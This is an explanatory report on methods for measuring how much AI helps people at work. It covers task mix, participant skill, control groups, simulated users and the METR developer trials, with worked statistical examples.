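On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI did better work, finished more of it and took about a quarter less time, so they were about 1.33 times as fast. On the brand case, their answers were correct 19 percentage points less often on average. The paper's abstract reports this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%. Consultants with the training did worse on the brand case than those with only GPT-4, though that difference could be due to chance.

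The last row of the table shows how graders who did not know the right answer rated the clarity and persuasiveness of each recommendation. They preferred the recommendations written with AI, even among the wrong ones. A study that measured only these ratings would have found a solid gain from AI on a task chosen so that AI would fail at it.

The gain on the shoe tasks also depended on who graded the work and by what criteria. The original graders rated overall quality 30–34% higher with AI. When design students with footwear experience rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, the gain was 12–14%.

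Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, among consultants with AI, those who scored in the bottom half on the opening task improved by 31% and the rest by 11%. Part of that gap would probably appear without AI, because some people score in the bottom half after one bad hour and tend to do better next time.

### How the mix of tasks sets the average

The 19-point loss comes from a single case that the researchers picked because GPT-4 got it wrong, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misled consultants. It also can't be averaged with the gains on the shoe tasks, which are on a different scale and come from different people.

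Suppose, though, that AI adds 10 points to accuracy on tasks that suit it and takes away 19 on tasks like the brand case. If a share *p* of the work suits the AI, then

average uplift = 10p − 19(1 − p).

A firm where 80% of the work suits the AI gains 4.2 points, while one where only half does loses 4.5. Gains and losses cancel out when about 66% of the work suits the AI. Both firms could run flawless randomised trials of the same model and get opposite results. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks tested resemble anyone's actual job.

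Researchers can report the gain for each kind of task so that readers can apply their own weights. Readers still need to know which kind of task they have, which was also hard for the consultants because the brand case looked no less suitable for AI than the shoe task. Which tasks suit AI also changes as models improve, so a case that was too hard for GPT-4 in 2023 may be easy for a current model.

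### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed that AI researchers test human-AI teams much more often, using what they call *centaur evaluations*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's guide to the proposal, *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three things that each evaluation must specify.

The human part covers who takes part and what training they may have. A developer might bring its own experts or draw on a common pool of crowd workers, and the same model would probably score higher with the experts. The interface covers what the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit an answer. Chang and colleagues, for example, changed the interface by switching off copy-and-paste. The scoring covers what counts as success and how much time and computing the team may use. Researchers measure the computing in *tokens*,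 the fragments of words that a language model takes in and produces.

The lab borrows a formula from economics to bring these limits into the score. If K is the number of tokens and L is the minutes of human time, then the performance of a team using model *i* is

Y = fᵢ(K, L).

In the earlier notation, the person alone scores H = fᵢ(0, L), the AI alone scores A = fᵢ(K, 0), and the team scores T = fᵢ(K, L). With this formula, we can ask what one more minute or token would add. Say a team scores 70 with ten minutes of a person's time and 76 with twenty. The extra ten minutes cost $10 if the person earns $60 an hour. If $1 of extra tokens would also have raised the score to 76, the firm should buy the tokens. The formula also shows a weakness in the usual comparison, because the AI alone gets the same tokens as the team but no extra budget to match the money spent on the person.

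Researchers can either open an existing benchmark to people, which the lab calls "centaurizing" it, or build new tasks for teams. *ChatBench*, for example, opened up MMLU, a well-known test with ready-made questions and an answer key. However, MMLU questions can be answered in one exchange, while new tasks can involve several steps, missing information and a division of labour, as real work does. New tasks take a lot of effort to write and have no earlier scores for comparison. The lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

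In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also want to score what people learn from working with the AI and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so testing AI alone encourages developers to build replacements for people. That is plausible, but employers' demand for automation would encourage this whatever the benchmarks measured.

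### Tasks built to need both

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, tried to write programming tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do well alone. They started with ordinary algorithms and made them harder for AI by adding vague requirements, diagrams in place of text, and old code with hardly any documentation, as in real projects. To slow people down, they added tedious coding and techniques that courses rarely teach, and set a 60-minute limit. They wrote 45 templates, which a program can fill in with different details to make new tasks.

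One template is based on a puzzle game in which the player removes matching pairs from a grid. The instructions don't explain what happens when a column is empty, but they refer to an old prototype that contains the rule, along with a search method that is far too slow. Working alone, the AI copied the slow search and ran out of time. A participant then told it to ignore the old code and simply keep removing pairs. That was still too slow, and the AI suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that had just changed. The participant would probably not have written all the code in time, and the AI alone had not noticed that the prototype was a distraction.

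Luo and colleagues kept a task template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 tasks made from it and two other models each solved at most one of ten. They then recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI for coding. Each participant did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.

| Who did the task | Attempts | Solved | 95% interval |
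|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 450 | 0.7% | 0.2–1.9% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing technical faults | 450 | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.9% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with AI | 90 | 31.1% | 22.5–41.3% |

People solved 28 tasks with AI and 17 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Augmentation and complementarity were both 12.2 points. The AI's score of almost zero is not much of a finding, because the researchers had excluded every template on which it did better. That exclusion also meant that any gain over the person alone would count as complementarity. The 12.2-point gain is better evidence that AI helps people with this kind of task. People could still do some of the tasks unaided, solving nearly one in five.

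The comparison was also uneven because teams used 2.2 million tokens per task, while the AI alone used 0.5 million. This probably made little difference, because giving the AI ten attempts at each task raised its success rate only to 3.1%.

Some participants working with AI failed because they accepted its misreading of the task, and others because they let it pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before looking at its work.

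Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They used the models available in July 2025, and coding models have improved so much since then that the templates may no longer be too hard for them. A team using the benchmark today would have to repeat the screening first. If a new model solves most of the tasks alone, the 45 templates will be of very little use for measuring what a person adds.

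### Using a model in place of the person

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) replaced the human worker with a weaker language model, so despite its name it has no human participants. In one condition, a stronger model wrote advice for seven tasks based on real work, and the weaker model produced the finished pieces. In another, the stronger model did the whole job. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without being told which condition each came from, and the researchers repeated everything ten times.

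The model that did best alone also gave the best advice on only two of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model, and only one model's advice improved its results on average. This is good evidence that a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well it helps another model. It is weaker evidence about how well a model helps people, who may ignore bad advice that a weak model would follow, or ask questions when the advice is unclear.

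*Simulated users* are a more common substitute. The tester instructs a language model to play someone with a goal, such as a customer who wants to change a flight, and has it talk to the AI being tested. The simulated customer costs very little and can be reused when the next model comes out.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how well this works. They used 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, from a benchmark called τ-bench that normally relies on a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Some of the comparisons used this formula:

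match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the model does something and H here is how often people do it. If people sound unsure in 20% of conversations and the model in 10%, the match is 67. The overall index averages six scores out of 100. Four cover the way users behave, one covers how often the AI succeeds with them, and one covers how they rate it afterwards.

The best simulator scored 76.0 for how closely it matched people, while separate groups of people matched each other at 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details upfront, and rarely complained about the AI's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the AI succeeds more often than it does with people. The simulators also rated the AI too generously. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

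The gap between simulators and people is smaller for a researcher who needs only success rates. The best simulator scored 88 on that part of the index, compared with 92 for people, but only 45 on communication style, compared with 87. The human participants were crowd workers following a script, so customers who have really lost a booking may resemble the simulators even less.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the AI's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, a difference three-quarters the size of the 12-point gain in *CentaurEval*. With simulated customers, hard tasks looked harder than they were with real users, and moderately difficult tasks looked easier. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

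Uplift is also hard to measure with simulated users, because a language model told to act like a novice still has whatever it learned in training, and nobody can remove that knowledge to find out how the novice would have done alone. Kulveit and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers use standalone tests for basic screening, simulated users for quick comparisons between designs, and real people when a system is close to release or a new field needs its first human-AI score.

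### The cost of keeping tasks current

Testing with real people may cost less than developers fear. If engineers repeated a standing set of 50 tasks with each new model, and each task took an hour with AI, one round would cost about $10,000 at $200 an hour. Specialists in a field such as cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. Luo and colleagues spent about $2,300 on participants and software for 180 attempts, but their participants were students. Those attempts took about 150 hours, which would have cost $30,000 at the engineers' rate.

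A budget of $10,000 covers one attempt at each task. If half the attempts succeed, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a big improvement between models but not a small one. Each task also needs a different engineer in each round.

The bigger problem is that tasks become less useful as tests over time. Their solutions may leak into a new model's training data. People also stop doing some of the work. Programmers used to spend hours writing standard parts of web pages by hand, and a test made of such tasks would now measure a job that AI has largely taken over. Tasks also become too easy for models, probably faster than other work does, because developers train on the same sort of valuable, easily checked tasks that make good tests. Templates like those in *CentaurEval* help against leaks by producing new versions of a task, but the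 new versions are no harder.

Replacing all 50 tasks in each round would solve the problem of leaked tasks, but then nobody could tell a better model from an easier set. A compromise is to replace ten in each round and compare the old and new models on the 40 they share, although those 40 are also the most likely to have leaked. For another $2,000, engineers can also do the ten new tasks with the old model, if it is still available. If the new model's lead is much larger on the old tasks than on the new ones, leaks are a likely reason.

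## Choosing and preparing the participants

Even with the same tasks and the same model, uplift depends on who takes part. People who do well without AI have less room to improve, but beginners may not know what to tell the model or may not notice when its answer is wrong. Researchers therefore have to specify whose gain they measured, and "users" is too vague.

### New and experienced support agents

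Much of the evidence that beginners gain most comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The company gave them an AI assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

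The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two people taught these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers compared how each agent's work changed after the agent got access with how it changed over the same months for agents without access. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers decided who went first.

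Simpler comparisons would have exaggerated the gain. Agents who never got the assistant resolved 1.7 issues per hour. Those who did get it resolved 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 suggests a gain of 47%. Comparing 2.5 with 2.0 suggests a gain of 25%, but some of that probably came from a few more months of practice. After allowing for such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an average gain of 15%.

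With the assistant, newer and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A likely reason is that the developer had trained the assistant partly on chats by the company's best agents, so they had little to learn from it.

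The 15% average therefore depends on the mix of staff. If new agents gain 30% and experienced ones gain nothing, a call centre where new agents handle half the work gains 15%, and one where they handle a tenth gains 3%. By industry estimates, about 60% of call-centre agents leave each year, so call centres always have many beginners. A firm whose staff stay for a decade would probably gain less.

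A newer trial found that the best agents can do clearly worse with AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and total chat length by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

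The weakest agents gained the most. Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again. Agents often handled several chats at once, and when the top agents used AI, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference from the control group, because some of the top agents in that group would also have slipped back towards the average.

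These figures are the effects of having access to the assistant. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of those with access never used one. The estimated effects of using it are about four times as large, but they apply only to agents who used it when given access. Weaker agents tended to use it more. Alibaba's "top performers" were the best of a group of near-beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have done the job for ten years.

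### Members of the public seeking medical advice

Beginners can do much worse when they have to explain the problem to the AI themselves. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom had no medical training. Doctors wrote the medical scenarios. In one, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

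| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual resources | over 40% | no worse than with a model |

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the scores for the models and their users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group scored over 40%, a statistically significant lead over the chatbot users. Uplift in identifying conditions was therefore negative, by at least 5 points. Comparing the models' 94.9% with the control group's score would have suggested a gain of about 50 points.

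According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes seemed to be the users' fault, mostly because they left out important symptoms. One person reported "severe stomach pains" without saying where or how often, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. Two other people had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and got advice from GPT-4o to seek emergency care. The other described a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room.

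Other failures came after the model had replied. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers say that chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but people didn't always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart.

A doctor would know that the sudden start of a headache matters, so doctors would probably have got better advice from the same models. The support agents needed that kind of knowledge less, because their assistant read the customer's messages directly. This may largely explain why beginners did well in one study and badly in the other.

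The trial used invented scenarios, and people may describe their own pain differently. It also used models from 2024, and OpenAI told the reporter that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If a model asks how quickly a headache began, the patient no longer has to know that this detail matters, so the gap between doctors and the public could narrow considerably.

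### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a similar explanation for findings across the wider literature. AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers when it supplies expertise the weak ones lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens the gap or does harm when users have to judge for themselves what to accept, as when Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which parts of an AI's open-ended business advice to follow.

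If AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker participants, the weaker ones haven't necessarily become better at the work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which less educated people gained more from AI, but notes that they may simply have handed more of the task over to the AI.

Participants' skill at using AI may matter more than their ability at the task. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

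### Measuring ability alone and ability with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to separate a person's ability when working alone from their ability when working with AI. They used the ChatBench data, in which 667 people each answered three questions alone and then nine with AI.

Comparing raw scores would be unfair because people got different questions. The researchers therefore used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is along with how able each person is. The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

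alone: P(correct) = f(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: P(correct) = f(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)

Here θᵢ (theta) is person *i*'s ability when working alone, and κᵢ (kappa) is their ability with AI. βⱼ (beta) is the difficulty of question *j* for people working alone, and γⱼ (gamma) is how much that difficulty changes when they have AI. The function f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

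A program estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the answers. It rates a question as harder if able people keep missing it, and a person as more able if they get hard questions right. About five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with AI, which lets the program compare participants who never saw the same questions. Three answers are very little evidence of anyone's ability without AI, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the average. Someone who gets all three right is rated as probably above average rather than perfect.

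Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1, and having AI doesn't change that (γ = 0). Anna is better than Ben alone, but Ben is better with AI:

| | Ability alone (θ) | Ability with AI (κ) | Chance of being right alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% | 73% |
| Ben | 0 | 2.5 | 27% | 82% |

Ben gains 55 points and Anna gains 11. An employer who chose between them by testing their unaided skill would pick Anna, even if the job involved using AI all day.

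The real data also support two separate abilities. A model with separate values for ability without AI (θ) and ability with AI (κ) was clearly better at predicting answers that had not been used to fit it than a model with one ability per person. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people who had answered six questions without AI, it was 0.64. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because three questions measure ability without AI poorly. Even if the correlation is 0.79, the top of the margin of error, 38% of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to ability without it.

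People with low ability when working alone gained the most from AI, which shrank the typical gap between people by about 35%. Riedl and Weidmann report a 59% reduction, but that figure is for the variance, which is in squared units. Part of the reduction is a ceiling effect, since the strongest people had few questions left to get right.

The researchers also looked at *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. They had language models score each participant's messages for signs of it, such as fitting a request to what the AI could do and what it had already been told. People with higher scores did better with AI but had no clear advantage when working alone. When a participant's messages on a question showed more theory of mind than was usual for that person, the AI's replies also tended to be better. Experience with chatbots would not easily explain this,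 because it hardly changes from one question to the next.

However, theory of mind scores explain only about 5% of the variation in the part of people's ability with AI that is unrelated to their ability alone. The scores also come from the participants' messages, so they may partly measure clear writing. The researchers adjusted for length, spelling and reading level, but accept that they can't show theory of mind caused the better results. Human raters also found theory of mind hard to judge, and the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

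A person's score with AI also depends on how readily they defer to it. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to 1,621 people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Some participants deferred far more than others, so how skilled they appeared at using AI would depend heavily on whether the AI was accurate.

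### Dealing with differences in AI literacy

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had several ways of dealing with participants' AI literacy: recruiting only people with a certain level of it, training everyone first, balancing it across the groups, or measuring it and adjusting the results. If half the participants are practised users who gain 20 points from AI and half are beginners who gain 4, the average gain is 12 points, but recruiting only practised users would raise it to 20.

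| Option | Uplift the trial would find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Screen out beginners | 20 points | Says nothing about beginners |
| Train everyone | Probably between 12 and 20 points | Measures AI and training together |
| Balance across groups | 12 points | The average describes neither kind of user |
| Measure and adjust | 20 and 4 points, or an average for any mix | Needs more participants |

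Screening suits a study of people who already use AI every day, and is easy if a short test can identify them. Self-ratings may be unreliable, since software developers have misjudged even whether AI made them faster. A study of what novices can do in a laboratory also needs screening, to exclude experts, but the researchers still have to decide whether the novices should be good at using AI.

Training participants makes sense if the employer will also train its staff, as the software company did. But training doesn't always help. On the brand case, consultants trained in writing prompts did no better than those who had only GPT-4, and possibly worse. If the training also covers the task itself, the control group needs that part too. Otherwise, the measured effect of AI will include what people learned from the training. Anand and Idan gave people conceptual maps to work with, which made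 their results less uneven.

Balancing matters most in small trials. With ten practised users and ten beginners, random assignment to two groups of ten will put at least seven practised users in the same group about 18% of the time. If seven practised users get AI, the estimate in this example rises from 12 points to 15.2, and if only three do, it falls to 8.8. To avoid this, researchers can randomise practised users and beginners separately, which takes almost no extra work.

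Measuring AI literacy makes a result useful to more people. If a trial finds that practised users gain 20 points and others gain 4, a firm where 80% of staff are practised users can work out that it should gain 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8 points. But the difference in gain between two equally large groups has twice the margin of error of the overall gain, so estimating both with the same precision takes four times as many people. Researchers also need to measure literacy before the trial starts. If they judge it from the same conversations that produced the final answers, people who happened to do well will look more skilled.

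For most trials, the best choice is probably to measure participants' AI literacy beforehand, balance it across the groups, and publish the results for each level, even if they are imprecise. Someone deciding whether a model will be safe in two years should pay most attention to the results for practised users, because today's beginners will have improved by then.

### What participants expect from AI

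Participants usually know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect the result. Psychologists call this an *expectancy effect*. Suppose AI itself adds 6 points. People who have it are excited and try harder, which adds 2 more, while people without it are disappointed and score 2 points lower. The measured uplift is then 10 points. If the graders also know who had AI and give those people 3 extra points, the measured uplift is 13.

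Blind grading, in which graders don't know which group produced each piece of work, removes those 3 points but not the other 4, because the extra effort and the disappointment have already affected the work. Researchers can also hide the groups' identities from whoever analyses the data, so that the analyst can't choose the method that gives the result they want. Graders may still recognise AI-written text. Researchers can check for this by asking them to guess which group each piece came from and seeing whether they do better than chance.

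Graders who don't know who had AI may still reward the wrong thing. Alibaba's customers were close to being blind graders, because only the agents could see the AI's suggestions. They rated agents who had the assistant higher, although just as many customers came back with the same problem. The graders of the consultants' brand case also preferred recommendations written with AI, even wrong ones. In such cases, checking answers against the facts would help more than hiding who had AI.

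The Alibaba trial also gives a rare hint about how much expectations matter. Agents who had access to the assistant but never used it showed no significant change in their main results, so merely being in the AI group seems to have made little difference to them. But people who never try a tool probably don't expect much from it, and keener agents may have reacted more to being given access.

When a trial compares two models, such as an old one and a new one, researchers can blind participants by putting both models behind the same chat window and not saying which is which. Both groups then start with the same expectations, so a difference in their scores comes from the models, but the trial can't show how much either model adds compared with no AI. When the control group has no AI, researchers can ask everyone before assignment how much they expect AI to help. If the optimists gain far more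 than equally skilled sceptics, expectations may account for part of the uplift.

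## Choosing a comparison when few people will work without AI

A study that compares AI with no AI needs people who will work without it. In software development, such people are becoming hard to find, and those who agree may not be typical developers. Researchers can pay more to recruit them, or they can compare AI with something other than no AI, which changes what the study measures.

### What the comparison group may use

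| The comparison group may use | What the difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No digital help | What AI and every other digital tool add together | Few people work this way |
| Internet search | What AI adds to information anyone can find | Search engines now include AI |
| Software people already have | What an organisation gains by adding AI | That software may also contain AI |
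| An older AI model | What the newer model adds | The gain over no AI stays unknown |

A developer measuring how much its model helps would-be attackers should let the comparison group search the internet, because attackers can. Otherwise the developer will credit the model with information that a search engine would have supplied. A comparison with no digital help makes sense mainly where people have none, as in a closed-book exam.

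Internet search no longer clearly counts as working without AI, because search engines often answer with a summary written by AI. METR's first trial with software developers allowed search engines during AI-free work but banned autocomplete tools that run on a language model. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study of ten programmers working on unfamiliar code, in which the five without AI could not use the AI overviews in search results. This stricter rule is closer to how search worked before chatbots, but METR's better matches how people who avoid chatbots search today.

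Another option is to let the comparison group use whatever they normally would, as the Oxford trial of medical advice did. Uplift measured this way will shrink as AI becomes part of people's normal habits, even if AI stays just as useful. The smaller figure is right for deciding whether to hand out one more AI tool, but it understates what AI contributes overall.

### Assigning tasks or assigning people

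When researchers randomise by task, each person does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between people mostly cancel out. If they randomise by person instead, each participant does all their tasks with AI or all of them without it, and these differences add to the margin of error.

The effect on precision can be large. Say *N* people do *m* tasks each, half of the work is in each condition, and AI helps everyone equally. If σ_p is the spread in ability between people and σ_t is the spread in one person's scores from task to task, the standard error of the estimated uplift is

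by task: 2σ_t / √(Nm)

by person: 2√((σ_p² + σ_t²/m) / N).

If 50 people each do 16 tasks, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points both between people and between tasks done by the same person, the 95% margin of error for the effect of AI is about 1.4 points when AI access is randomised by task and 5.7 points when it is randomised by person. A trial that randomised by person would need 850 people to match the precision of one that randomised by task with 50.

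Randomising by task requires every participant to accept doing about half of the work without AI. If participants choose their own tasks, they may hold back the ones they least want to do without AI. What they learn from AI on one task may help them with the next. Randomising by person avoids some of these problems, but it requires half the participants to give up AI completely. People who dislike this may refuse to join, or may drop out when they learn their group.

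### Developers who took longer with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised by task in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

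Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

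Because developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not make them look more productive just by producing more code. Earlier studies that counted lines of code or completed pieces of work could have overstated productivity in this way, since AI can write longer code that does the same thing.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers measured the change in time as

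S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The simple averages gave S = 34%, meaning that tasks took 34% longer with AI. But chance had put slightly bigger tasks in the AI condition. Developers had forecast that those would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

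where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The coefficient β (beta) captures the difference between tasks with the same forecast, and S = e^β − 1. The logarithms make the effect proportional, so that a few very long tasks don't dominate the result. With this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

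The researchers found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The AI was not very reliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, which suggests that beginners, or experts on a new project, might have done better.

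Inaccurate timekeeping does not seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own reports. Hourly pay gave the developers little reason to hurry, but this was true both with and without AI.

Sixteen people is still a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. A calculation that treated the developers themselves as a random sample gave a somewhat wider interval. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between groups of people as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeats of the trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. Nobody knows whether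 AI's effects vary that much. The trial is also better evidence about these developers in early 2025 than about programmers in general, and the tools have improved greatly since then.

### Feeling faster

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase.

Experts' forecasts were less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

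Developers could easily make this mistake because they never find out how long a task would have taken under the other condition. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have confused less effort with less time. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which could be sensible if they valued easier work even when it was somewhat slower.

The developers were far too optimistic about how much time AI would save on average, but their forecasts still gave some indication of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. In 2026, 349 technical workers told METR that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, but those estimates may also be too high.

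### A repeat that lost its keenest users

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
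|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means AI saved time. Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having no effect. The new developers seem to have gained less than the returning ones. The first trial gave reason to expect the opposite, because AI seemed to do worst on large, old projects. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be chance.

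METR (2026) called the data an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. By late 2025, many developers were using *agents*, AI systems that can carry out a whole task with little supervision. More of them said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was losing people who expected AI to help them most. A developer from the first trial had already said they were unlikely to take part again for this reason.

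METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. A developer who thinks AI makes them twice as fast expects two hours of work without AI to take an hour longer than it would with AI, and METR now offered $100 for those two hours instead of $300. A developer who thinks AI makes no difference expects to lose no time by taking part, whatever the rate.

Of the developers who did join the trial, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

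This shrinks the estimate. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the four that suit it best.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| All except two that suit AI | 16 | 12.4 | 22.5% |
| Only the six ordinary tasks | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

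The coin toss works perfectly in every row. The estimate in the last row is correct for the six tasks the developer submitted, but a reader who takes it as the effect on all of the developer's work will underestimate the saving by two-thirds. Adding more developers who behave the same way would shrink the margin of error around 10% without bringing the estimate closer to 30%.

Some developers in the trial also failed to finish AI-free tasks, and one finished none of them. This distorts the comparison more than keeping a task back does, because it happens after the coin toss and leaves finished tasks that are no longer comparable between the two conditions. For example, four AI-free tasks might take 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours, and four similar tasks 1, 1, 2 and 4 hours with AI, so that AI cuts the average from 3 hours to 2. If the developer gives up on the 8-hour task, the AI-free average falls to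 1 hour 20 minutes, and tasks seem to take 50% longer with AI. Adjusting for forecasts helps if the developer expected the task to take 8 hours, but not if it turned out much harder than it looked. In the first trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished in each condition, seven without AI and six with it.

Agents also made the time records hard to interpret, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If the agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends another 20 giving instructions and checking the result, the developer could record 60 minutes or 20. For a task that takes an hour without AI, recording 60 minutes shows no saving, while recording 20 shows a saving of two-thirds. The 60-minute figure is right if the developer sat and waited for the agent, and the 20-minute figure is right if they did other useful work in that time.

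Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed too, such as in how many tests they wrote. Others had started choosing different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so time saved no longer matched the value of what they produced.

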